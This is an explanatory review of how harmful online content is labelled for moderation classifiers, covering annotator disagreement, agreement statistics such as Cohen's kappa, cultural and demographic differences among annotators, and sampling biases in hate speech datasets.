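# Defining harmful online content consistently: annotators, cultures, official standards and shared taxonomies

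## What a harm label is and how agreement on it is measured

Social media platforms, news sites and AI companies sort content by the harm it may do. A harm label records how a single item was sorted, for example as hate speech, a threat of violence or harmless. Classifiers, which are programs that take a post and output a label, now do much of this sorting. They rely on posts that people labelled by hand, and those people often disagree.

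Part of the trouble is that the categories are loosely defined. Hate speech is, roughly, speech that attacks people for who they are. Laws and platform rules usually narrow this to attacks based on listed protected characteristics, such as race, religion or sex, but the lists differ, and so do the definitions of an attack.

Annotators, the people or models that assign labels, could disagree about the post "People from [group] should not be allowed to rent here." It contains no slur or threat. One annotator might label it hate speech because it singles out a group. Another might choose discrimination, the label for content that denigrates people or calls for unequal treatment because of a protected characteristic. If the post works as an appeal to local landlords, it could be incitement, which is speech that urges others to discrimination, hostility or violence. It could also be none of these,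 just an unpleasant opinion about housing. The label also depends on the group, which might be a nationality, a religion or the students of a nearby college.

### From posts to a classifier

To build a classifier, a team first collects posts. Few teams sample at random, because harmful posts are rare in ordinary traffic. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text and found that 73 used keyword search. The team then writes an annotation guideline, which tells annotators what each label covers. Usually several annotators label each post, and the team combines their answers into a gold label, which it treats as correct. Teams used a simple majority vote in 48 of the surveyed datasets, brought in extra annotators from outside the original pool in 27, and discarded the disputed posts in 9.

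The team then trains a model on most of the labelled posts, adjusting it until its outputs match the gold labels. The team holds back the remaining posts and scores the model by how well its outputs match their gold labels.

Everything that uses the labels therefore depends on the guideline, but Wang and colleagues found no reported definition for 23 of the 135 datasets (17%) and no clear account of quality checks for 69.

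Large language models have changed part of this routine, because a platform can now give a model its written policy instead of training it on labelled posts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, using the policy of Bluesky, a social media platform. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that were right with the share of harmful posts found. On randomly drawn posts, the best model scored 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Testing the models still required human labels to establish which posts were harmful. Two of the paper's co-authors judged all 4,000 posts in the benchmark, and a third settled their disagreements.

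### What inconsistent labels do

Suppose two annotators work through separate batches that both contain posts like the rental one. One marks them hateful and the other doesn't. The training set then contains nearly identical sentences with opposite labels, and no model can match both. The model may label such posts almost at random, or it may rely on an accident of the data, such as a word that happened to be more common in the stricter annotator's batch. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report this problem in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, which describes building OpenAI's moderation classifier. Imprecise instructions left annotators to rely on their own judgment, and the model had trouble learning from the resulting labels.

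A dataset can also be internally consistent but conflict with other datasets. *xList-Hate* (2026) reviews evidence that hate speech classifiers perform considerably worse on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. This is partly because datasets differ in their definitions and labelling criteria, and partly because the models learned shortcuts specific to their training data.

Label errors can also make a classifier's score too low or too high. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that disagreed with the gold label on 597 of 1,922 test posts from HateXplain, a crowd-labelled dataset. Two researchers reviewed the disputed posts and found problems with 335 of the labels. Some posts marked normal contained derogatory language about an identity, and the distinction between hateful and merely offensive posts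 was inconsistent. So more than half of the model's apparent errors may have been errors in the labels. The review probably makes the model look better than it is, because it covered only the posts where the model and the label disagreed. Any wrong label that the model matched still counted as a correct answer.

Combining annotators' labels can also inflate a model's score by hiding disagreement. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) re-scored a toxic comment detection task usually measured by ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). They estimated how often annotators contradict themselves, removed that noise, and compared the model's predictions with each annotator's stable opinion. The score fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

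Even a clean score depends on how the benchmark defines "unsafe". *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) puts seven safety benchmarks into one format but keeps their different definitions. In one, the unsafe items are immoral actions, and in another they are statements about groups that human raters scored as toxic. A model could therefore do well on the first and badly on the second without being inconsistent.

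### Why annotators disagree

Two annotators who split over the rental post may have done so for quite different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason.

One annotator may have skimmed the post and missed the "not". Such carelessness is noise, and the same person might answer differently tomorrow. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks, though inattention may not explain all of that. Quality control addresses this noise through training, hidden test items, and enough labels per post for correct answers to outvote mistakes.

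Or both annotators may have read carefully, under a guideline that defines hate speech as an "attack" on a protected group. If the guideline doesn't specify whether keeping people out of housing counts as an attack, each annotator has to guess. Extra votes help little, because they only show which guess is more common. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, argue this from work at the technology company Cisco. When language models from two vendors read the same short definition and disagree about a conversation, the team treats the definition as incomplete and rewrites it. Their sources for the harassment category contradicted one another on whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counted, so the team had to debate the point and write down a ruling. But disagreement doesn't always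 show that a definition is incomplete, since a model can also misapply a clear rule. One of the smaller models in their tests kept disagreeing with the others even under the long definition. Still, an incomplete definition needs to be extended, because more careful annotation can't supply what it leaves out.

The last possibility is that the annotators differ in what they value or what they know. One regards the choice of tenants as a landlord's private business, and the other has been refused a flat. Differences in knowledge are easier to resolve. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, a word that members of the insulted group now use among themselves. Whether a post containing the word is hateful depends on who wrote it, so an annotator who sees only the text cannot tell. The team can supply the missing context or recruit people who know the community.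 Neither step resolves a difference in values, so somebody has to decide whose view the label will express or else record the views separately.

*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) measured how often each cause of disagreement occurs. A trained linguist sorted 2,574 tweets on which five crowd workers had split over offensiveness, and attributed 1,699 to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguity such as sarcasm, 360 to missing information and 12 to sloppy work. The low count for sloppy work may not hold for ordinary crowd tasks, because the dataset came from a project with strict quality control. The 1,699 tweets attributed to subjectivity include some with casual swearing, which offended some annotators but not others. A sentence about swear words in the guideline would have settled many of those disagreements.

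For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked annotators to review their own disagreements with the others' answers in view, whereas a linguist sorting other people's labels has to guess at their motives. The annotators had answered several questions about what each of 47 English Reddit comments implied. Depending on the question, their answers were identical for 34% to 82% of the comments. After they corrected slips and counted compatible answers as agreement (for example, when two people had picked out different targets and both were right), they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. They called most of the remaining disagreements subjective, meaning that they disagreed with the other reading but accepted it as valid. The sample is small and fairly easy, since it contains only comments that all the annotators had already agreed had a toxic implication.

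### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same label, usually corrected for agreement by chance. The uncorrected version, percentage agreement, is the share of posts with matching labels. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, that percentage agreement can overstate reliability, especially when one label is much more common than the rest. Harm labels nearly always have this imbalance.

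Suppose annotators A and B label 100 posts as follows.

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not hateful | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They match on 5 + 85 posts, so observed agreement is 0.90. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, sets this against the agreement they would reach if each kept the same rate of flagging but scattered the flags blindly. Both would then flag a post with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and both would clear it with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Chance agreement is 0.82, and

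kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means the annotators agree perfectly, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

Most of the 0.90 observed agreement comes from the 85 easy posts, which both annotators cleared. They agreed on 5 of the 15 posts that at least one of them called hateful. If the batch had instead contained 45 posts that both flagged, 45 that both cleared and the same number of disagreements, observed agreement would still be 0.90, but kappa would be 0.80. B would also have matched A on 90 posts by clearing all 100 without reading them.

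Real traffic is more lopsided than this. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of random Bluesky posts unsafe. Markov and colleagues found hateful content involving threats in 0.017% of sampled user prompts. At that rate, an annotator who never flagged anything would agree with a careful auditor more than 99.9% of the time. Markov and colleagues concluded that random audits were inefficient, so for each category they check ten samples that annotators labelled as harmful and ten that the model scored as probably harmful, and compute F1 on those.

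Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. It uses the share of annotator pairs that agree on each post. If two of three annotators label a post "hateful" and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, so the post scores 1/3. The average score over all posts replaces observed agreement in the formula, and chance agreement is calculated from the overall proportions of the labels. Every post must have the same number of labels.

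Krippendorff's alpha doesn't have that requirement, so it suits projects in which not everyone labels everything. It also works for ratings on a scale, where it can treat two close ratings as a smaller disagreement than two distant ones. The formula is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). For the 100 posts above, that is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or about 0.45. This differs slightly from kappa because alpha corrects for sample size.

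Chance correction also has a weakness with rare labels. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas as low as 0.000 where two annotators mostly agreed but one had chosen the dominant label every time. The paper treats this as an artefact and also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the 100 posts, AC1 is about 0.88, compared with raw agreement of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.44. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha. That is sensible, but for anyone looking for a rare harm, a low chance-corrected score is arguably the one to worry about, because an annotator who never flags anything has given no evidence of being able to recognise the harm.

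There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable kappa. On a common scale from 1977, Landis and Koch classified kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, but they offered no evidence for the cut-offs. In *Digital Guardians*, Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025) describe a kappa of 0.6078 on German newspaper comments as substantial, while Sandri and colleagues described a kappa of 0.591 as moderate after a second linguist re-sorted 200 of the disputed tweets. A high kappa does not show that the labels are correct, because two annotators with the same blind spot about the rental post will agree on it.

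### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

The meaning of a low kappa depends on what the team asked annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one written standard whatever their own view, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own view and the team keeps the differences as data. For the rental post, the prescriptive question is whether it meets the guideline's criteria for hate speech, and the descriptive question is whether the annotator personally finds it hateful.

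Prescriptive annotation suits an engineer who needs a model to enforce a platform's policy. Disagreement between annotators then means that someone misapplied the guideline or that the guideline was inadequate. A single gold label makes sense because all annotators apply the same standard, which outsiders can read and object to. Röttger and colleagues concede that some subjectivity remains, since no guideline covers every post.

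The descriptive kind suits a researcher who wants to know who finds what hateful, or a team that wants to estimate how acceptable a model's decisions would be to different users. A low kappa may then mean only that people differ, so the team cannot use it to judge whether the annotators did their work well. Soft labels preserve the information the team set out to collect by storing the spread of answers (60% hateful, for example), which a majority vote would discard.

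Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets have aimed neither to apply one standard nor to record the range of annotators' views. Annotators got too little guidance to judge consistently, but the teams merged their answers as if everyone had applied the same standard. A descriptive dataset, which records the range of views, has the same problems as a survey. The team must define a population and recruit enough people from it, which can mean dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each post, and the results depend on whom the team recruits.

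## Choosing annotators: how culture and background change the label

A team that recruits annotators in Singapore will get different labels from a team that recruits in South Africa, even if both use the same posts and definition. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) measured such differences using CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 posts in English. Five people in each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) read the United Nations' definition of hate speech and some examples, then marked each post as hate or not hate. The majority answer in each country became that country's label.

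The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

The team took 980 of the posts from an older, mainly American dataset. To find the other 600, the team had people in the four remaining countries name the groups that attract abuse locally and the words that abusers use, then searched Reddit and YouTube comments for those words. Pairs of countries agreed on an average of 80.5% of the older posts but only 76.2% of the local ones.

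Two of the researchers then read 400 of the 692 disputed posts and assigned each a likely cause, using the categories that Sandri and colleagues had applied to tweets. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific cause, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. Ambiguity had explained only about a fifth of the disputes among Sandri and colleagues' crowd workers, so sarcasm may be harder to recognise across countries. But the two studies used different posts and coders, and both sets of coders were guessing at the annotators' reasons.

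Recruitment may also partly explain why Singapore's labels differed most from the other countries'. The team recruited Singaporean annotators through a crowdsourcing platform it used nowhere else, and people on different platforms may differ in ways unrelated to nationality. The platform probably isn't the whole explanation, because the American annotators also came from a platform used only for them and still agreed closely with the British.

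### Other languages, more countries

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, ran a similar experiment across languages. They translated the English captions of 300 memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five native speakers in each of five countries (the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China) labelled every meme in their own language. All five countries agreed on 44% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed on 78%, and the United States and India on 67%. American annotators called 51% of the memes hateful, and Chinese annotators 63%.

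Agreement between countries varied widely by topic. Two countries agreed, on average, on 78% of memes about religion and 61% of memes about transgender people. The United States and China agreed on only 42% of the memes about transgender people, though this figure is rough because only three of the dataset's 45 image templates covered that topic.

The team asked seven bilingual people with ties to both countries why Indians and Americans disagreed. Their explanations were also guesses, but they knew both cultures. Of these explanations, 53.6% concerned sensitivity about minorities or differing social norms, and another 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes that exist in only one of the two countries. Language errors accounted for 5.2%, so bad translation was not the main problem.

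*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) has the widest recruitment so far, with 4,309 people from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments on a five-point scale from not offensive at all to extremely offensive, and each of the 4,554 comments received at least three ratings from every region. Regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, a gender or a sexual orientation, the comments that matter most for hate speech. The team chose half the comments because they had divided earlier annotators, so the dataset overstates how often people disagree in general.

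Half the participants received a one-sentence description of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own idea of it. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same ratings, found significant regional differences in both halves. The description relied on words like "rude" and "vulgar", which people also interpret differently. CREHate and *Multi3Hate* also used a short general definition. None of these experiments tested whether a long guideline, with rulings on specific cases, would reduce the differences.

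Teams sometimes need annotators to judge how bad a post is as well as whether it breaks a rule. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content, from clickbait to child exploitation. For each kind, participants stated how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers rescaled and averaged these amounts to rank the harms for each country.

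No two countries produced the same ranking. India and the Philippines came closest, with a correlation of 0.89, and Egypt and Vietnam were among the furthest apart, at 0.63. For both the sexualisation of minors and depictions of self-injury, the highest and lowest national rankings were 45 places apart. Countries also ranked types of hate speech differently. Americans and Brazilians gave relatively high rankings to calls for exclusion, which would include the post about not renting to a group, while Vietnamese and Indonesians gave relatively high rankings to dehumanising language.

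Countries agreed more about the most and least severe harms than about those in the middle. This is partly because a harm can only rank near the top overall if most countries rank it there. Some of the disagreement about the middle harms is probably sampling noise too, because only about 100 people rated each harm in each country. CREHate and *Multi3Hate*, which both checked for noise, have since confirmed that national differences also affect yes-or-no labels.

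### Testing whether a gap is more than noise

Two panels of five people will disagree about some posts even if they all come from the same town. To see how much of the disagreement between countries was due to this ordinary variation between people, Lee and colleagues drew two random panels of five from each post's 25 answers, regardless of nationality, and checked whether their majority labels matched. Over 100,000 repetitions, the random panels' labels matched on about 81% of posts, compared with an average of 78.8% for pairs of countries.

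So most of the disagreement between countries is what any two small panels would produce. Nationality added about two percentage points on average and seven for Singapore and South Africa. Agreement between those two countries was more than eight standard deviations below the random average, so the gap is too large to be chance, but it is much smaller than the raw 26%. In *Multi3Hate*, random panels agreed on 79% of memes and panels from different countries on 74%, and the gap was 12 points for the United States and India. The three closest pairs of countries agreed at least as often as random panels.

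This comparison probably understates the effect of nationality somewhat. The random panels mix people from all five countries, so national differences add to the disagreement between panels. Two panels from the same country would be a better baseline, but they would require at least ten annotators per country for each post, and CREHate has five.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, offer a method that doesn't need majority labels. It begins with two agreement scores. One compares each annotator in a group with the other members, using Krippendorff's alpha. The other is calculated in much the same way but pairs each member with people outside the group. Dividing the two gives the group association index:

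index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else.

An index of 1 means members of a group agree with one another no more than they agree with outsiders. In the *D3CODE* ratings, agreement was 0.143 among North Americans and 0.110 between them and everyone else, for an index of about 1.3. For the region covering China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, both figures were 0.087, for an index of 1.00.

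The team then checks whether an index of 1.3 could be due to chance. It keeps the ratings fixed and shuffles the annotators' profiles, so that a random set of people become the "North Americans". It recalculates the index and repeats the process thousands of times. If the shuffled index reaches 1.3 in fewer than 5% of the runs, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling whole profiles keeps each person's ratings together, whereas simpler tests wrongly treat 40 ratings from one strict annotator as 40 independent pieces of evidence. A team that tests dozens of groups will still find a few false positives, so Prabhakaran and colleagues also report which results remain significant after a correction for multiple tests.

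The index should be read alongside the two scores. All the regional scores in *D3CODE* were below 0.15, so even a region with a high index had little internal agreement. A high index also doesn't show why a group agrees. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the method to 350 chatbot conversations that 104 Americans had rated for safety. White men, of whom there were only nine, had an index of 1.26, mostly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". They may have differed from the others only in how bad a conversation had to be before they called it unsafe.

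### Differences within a country

One objection to recruiting annotators by country is that people from the same country also disagree with one another. Later data mostly support the conclusion of Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*. Agreement within each CREHate country ranged from an alpha of 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.57 within samples from English-speaking countries, whose annotators labelled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. These scores are moderate at best, and replacing annotators from one country with annotators from another cannot remove the disagreement they reflect.

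Broad categories can also hide groups whose members agree with one another. The region around China had an index of 1.00 overall, but people over 50 there had an index of 2.2, while those between 30 and 50, who agreed with outsiders more than with one another, had an index of 0.4. Among the Americans who rated chatbot conversations, White people as a whole had an index of 0.91, but White men scored 1.26 and White women 0.75.

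The regional groupings are rough. *D3CODE* puts Singapore in an "Indian Cultural Sphere" with India. Lee and colleagues, however, describe Singapore as a mix of Chinese, Malay and Indian communities and suggest studying the differences between them. Davani and colleagues did not analyse caste, which matters a good deal to what counts as an insult in India.

Moral values may explain more of the variation in ratings than country or region. Participants in the 21-country study also answered a questionnaire about six moral concerns, including care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding contamination and degradation). In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani and colleagues found that an individual's answers affected the ratings more than the typical answers in that person's country, and concluded that moral values mattered far more than region.

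In their *D3CODE* paper, however, Davani and colleagues sorted participants into six clusters with similar moral values, and only one cluster had an index significantly above 1, compared with six of the eight regions. The two results are compatible because someone who cares a lot about purity may rate everything more harshly without agreeing with other such people about which comments are worst. A moral questionnaire might therefore help a team recruiting annotators to explain why some are strict and others lenient, but it wouldn't obviously produce a panel that agrees.

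### What annotators know

Country does work fairly well as a proxy for local knowledge. One meme in *Multi3Hate* has the caption "just in time for new year in cologne". People filed about 1,200 criminal complaints over events in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a bitter argument about refugees followed. Only the German annotators labelled the meme hateful. Someone who hasn't heard of these events could think the caption is about a party.

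Local annotators can also be more lenient than foreign ones, possibly because they know the context better. A comment in CREHate calls the attitude of Malays "holier than thou" and "kinda sickening". Most Australian and British annotators labelled it hate, but most Singaporean annotators did not. The Singaporeans may have recognised a familiar complaint about religious manners, or they may have been used to hearing Malays, a minority in Singapore, described this way, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

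The lower agreement on CREHate's local posts fits this explanation, since those posts more often depended on references outsiders would miss. But many were also comments under news videos, where people argue about divisive subjects, so missing knowledge is probably not the only cause.

Asking annotators to say when they don't understand is a weak safeguard. In *D3CODE*, people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose "I do not understand this message" for about 6% of comments, compared with about 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and in the region around China. The comments were in English and came from English-language sites, so one would expect the opposite. Some participants may have been reluctant to admit confusion or unaware that they had missed something.

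### Belonging to the targeted group

In 2016 Zeerak Waseem compared crowd workers' labels with those of feminist and anti-racist activists on the same tweets. The crowd workers called more of the tweets hate speech, which surprised people who had expected activists to object more readily. The result suggested that outsiders react to alarming words, while better-informed readers consider how the writer uses them.

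*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger American study, found something similar for group membership. It collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, with each post rated by three members of the targeted group and three outsiders. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called more posts toxic overall, especially those about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people. The pattern reversed for posts about Asians, where outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. So a team can't correct for outsiders' judgments by making them all more lenient.

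The 27.5% includes ordinary noise, because two three-person panels from the same group would also disagree on some posts. The question may also have widened the gap, because it asked annotators whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group, which outsiders could only guess. The posts were machine-generated, as were the conversations that the team added around many of them. Still, the two sides' ratings differed significantly, and the difference between Asians and the other groups is hard to attribute to noise alone.

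Members of a targeted group also disagree with one another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge tweets containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement (alpha) was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. When annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, alpha was 0.18, only slightly higher than the 0.15 when they assumed the writer was an outsider.

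Only 21 people completed the labelling, all recruited through organisations for AI researchers, and they received no training. They also saw the tweets without the surrounding conversation, and more context might well improve agreement. In interviews, though, annotators attributed their interpretations to family and personal history, which seeing more of the conversation wouldn't change.

### Attitudes and politics

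In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 short posts, then answer questions about their politics, views on free speech and beliefs about race. Five of the posts were anti-Black, such as "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. The correlation was −0.44 for conservative politics and −0.47 for valuing the freedom to offend.

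Race itself mattered less. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and White participants rated them 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, found the same pattern for racist beliefs, though the result for free speech fell just short of significance. That study measured each attitude with a single question, which may have made the effect harder to detect.

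These correlations are partly circular. Someone's belief that racial inequality is a myth already largely implies what they think of a post about government benefits. *Who and What?* (2026) has the same problem. Only two annotator traits predicted toxicity ratings across all three splits of its data: whether the person was fine with seeing the post, and whether they thought it should be removed. Both nearly restate the toxicity question. Demographic traits predicted ratings less consistently.

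*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) looked at posts that split annotators into opposing camps and found that ethnicity and gender consistently explained some of the split. This doesn't necessarily conflict with *Who and What?*, because ethnicity could matter a great deal for a few divisive posts and still add little to predictions of ratings in general. The evidence that annotators' attitudes affect their labels is strong, at least in the United States, but a team can rarely use it for recruitment. Few teams would want to screen out annotators for their politics, and half the users might reject labels from a panel with uniform politics.

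### Dialect and law

Sap and colleagues also included harmless posts in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and spelling conventions. More conservative annotators, and those with higher scores for racist beliefs, were more likely to rate these posts as toxic. These annotators therefore tended to under-report attacks on Black people and over-report ordinary writing in a dialect that many Black people use. A team can treat this mechanism as an error more safely than any of the others, because no common definition of hate speech makes a dialect harmful. The team can state this in its guideline. There is little evidence on other dialects.

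The evidence that local law affects labels is weaker. Some countries, including Germany and Austria, require platforms to remove Holocaust denial, and people who grow up under such a rule might see more speech as hateful. *Harmless Cursing or Hateful Comments* (2020) tested ten social media posts and found that Americans and Europeans differed in what they perceived as hate speech, but Europeans also differed among themselves. Countries differ in history and politics as well as law, so this kind of comparison can't isolate the effect of law.

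*Multi3Hate* provides some evidence against a large role for law. The United States protects most hateful speech and Germany makes some of it a crime, yet annotators from these two countries agreed more often than those from any other pair. German annotators flagged more memes than American annotators (59% compared with 51%), as one would expect if the law had a modest influence. Nobody seems to have asked annotators what they thought the law was and compared their answers with their labels.

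### Which pool to recruit

Annotators from the place where a post was written are the natural choice when its meaning depends on slang or local events, but they can be hard to find. *D3CODE* aimed for 100 people per country but recruited only 43 in South Korea and 57 in Qatar, and Bui and colleagues had to accept Indian and Chinese annotators who lived abroad. Local recruitment also tends to let the local majority decide how posts about local minorities are labelled. If the Singapore panel for the post about Malays had included no Malays, it would have understood the local context but would hardly have been neutral.

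People from the targeted group can catch harm that others miss, and can recognise when a frightening word is harmless. Suvarna and colleagues used ratings from members of the targeted group as the gold label. Chance and colleagues, whose team shares two members with theirs, argue that membership alone doesn't make a label reliable. Reading abuse aimed at oneself is also unpleasant. Of the 54 people who signed up for the study of reclaimed slurs, 21 finished, and each received a $45 gift card. Some may have dropped out for ordinary reasons, but those who found the material hardest to read were probably among the first to leave, which would also bias the labels. In some countries it isn't safe to ask annotators about their gender identity or sexual orientation, so the team may be unable to identify the people it wants.

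Trained experts suit a project that applies one written standard, because they learn the guideline thoroughly and the team can correct them when they depart from it. However, they cost more per label, and a small group may come to share assumptions that nobody outside it would accept. They also need to know the subject as well as the guideline. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites earlier work in which graduate students read posts differently from people with lived experience of what the posts described. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) argues that expert raters can settle what counts as spam or phishing but not what counts as toxic, because toxicity is inherently subjective. That is a good argument against using experts to find out what the public thinks, but it has less force when their job is to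 apply a rule that someone else has written.

A mixed pool shows where groups differ, but it needs many labels. *D3CODE* required more than 150,000 ratings for its 4,554 comments. The benefit also disappears if the team takes a majority vote, because the largest group in the pool then decides the label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines this problem in HateXplain. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, in which a broad pool first labels a small pilot set. The team then runs the shuffle test on those labels and pays for diversity in the main project only along the lines that mattered in the pilot.

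Asking annotators to predict another group's answers is cheaper still. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) calls this vicarious annotation. The outsiders in *ModelCitizens* were in effect doing this too, and their results suggest that such predictions need checking against the group's own answers.

Using a language model instead of human annotators doesn't avoid the choice of pool, because the model's labels match some countries' annotators better than others'. In CREHate, GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones, and naming the country in the prompt made almost no difference. Bui and colleagues tested five models that read both images and text, and the answers were closest to the American labels in 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. A team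 can check by comparing a model's answers with labels from each country the team serves.

Cost often decides who labels the data. Large projects hire through crowdsourcing sites and outsourcing firms, and Davani and colleagues note that a disproportionate share of this workforce lives in the Global South. Many of the posts come from American platforms, so the labels may not reflect the views of either the posts' writers or the classifier's users. The work can also harm the people who do it. Jiang and colleagues cite research on commercial content moderators who burned out under a factory-like routine of disturbing material, and who avoided talking about it at home so as not to burden their families. Budgeting for shorter shifts, counselling and the right to skip a post reduces the savings from low pay per label.

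For a team that has to enforce one policy, the best compromise is probably to train annotators from the places the content comes from, and to pay members of targeted groups to review the guideline and the disputed posts. This uses their knowledge without making them read everything. A team that wants to record how different people react needs the mixed pool, with enough people from each group to run the test. Either way, the team should record who its annotators were, with their consent and in categories that don't put them at risk. Wang and colleagues found no annotator demographics for 78 of their 135 datasets, so nobody can check whether a different pool would have labelled those posts differently.

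## Checking the data: how sources and earlier label schemes differ

Even when a team recruits its annotators carefully, a classifier can learn a meaning for a label that the team didn't intend, because it learns from the posts that carry the label. If most of the posts about football in a dataset are sexist, the classifier may learn to treat football as a sign of abuse.

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) found this problem in a widely used set of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Waseem and Hovy had searched Twitter for slurs and other terms that tend to accompany abuse, and the results included many tweets about whether women should be football commentators. Words like "commentator" and "football" appeared almost exclusively in the abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the set and ran it on 500 new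 tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier marked 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were.

### How teams find harmful posts

Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 tweets might contain only ten abusive ones. In the six datasets they compared, the abusive share ranged from 9.6% to 58.1%.

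Three of the six teams started with a random sample, then added posts that were likely to be abusive, such as those from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The other three chose topics or search terms from the start. The two methods collected different kinds of abuse. In the first three datasets, 65% to 77% of the abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive terms. In the other three, only 33% to 51% did, and the rest relied on stereotypes, jokes or sarcasm. Classifiers trained on different datasets can therefore learn quite different things, even when the datasets use the same definition of abuse.

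Other ways of collecting posts can also skew a dataset. Wang and colleagues found 26 datasets built from pages or forums where the creators expected abuse, and 25 built by following particular users. Following users can fill a category with one person's writing. In Waseem and Hovy's set, one account posted 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts posted more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could do well on that set by recognising three people's writing styles.

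The share of harmful posts in a dataset also affects how good a classifier looks. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a dataset of 1,000 posts with 350 hateful ones, it makes 280 correct flags and about 33 wrong ones, so 90% of its flags are right. In 1,000 posts of ordinary traffic with 7 hateful ones, the same classifier makes about 6 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so only 10% are right.

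In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the difference using 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The researchers scored publicly available classifiers by average precision, which summarises the share of flagged posts that are hateful as a classifier flags more posts. The average score was 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

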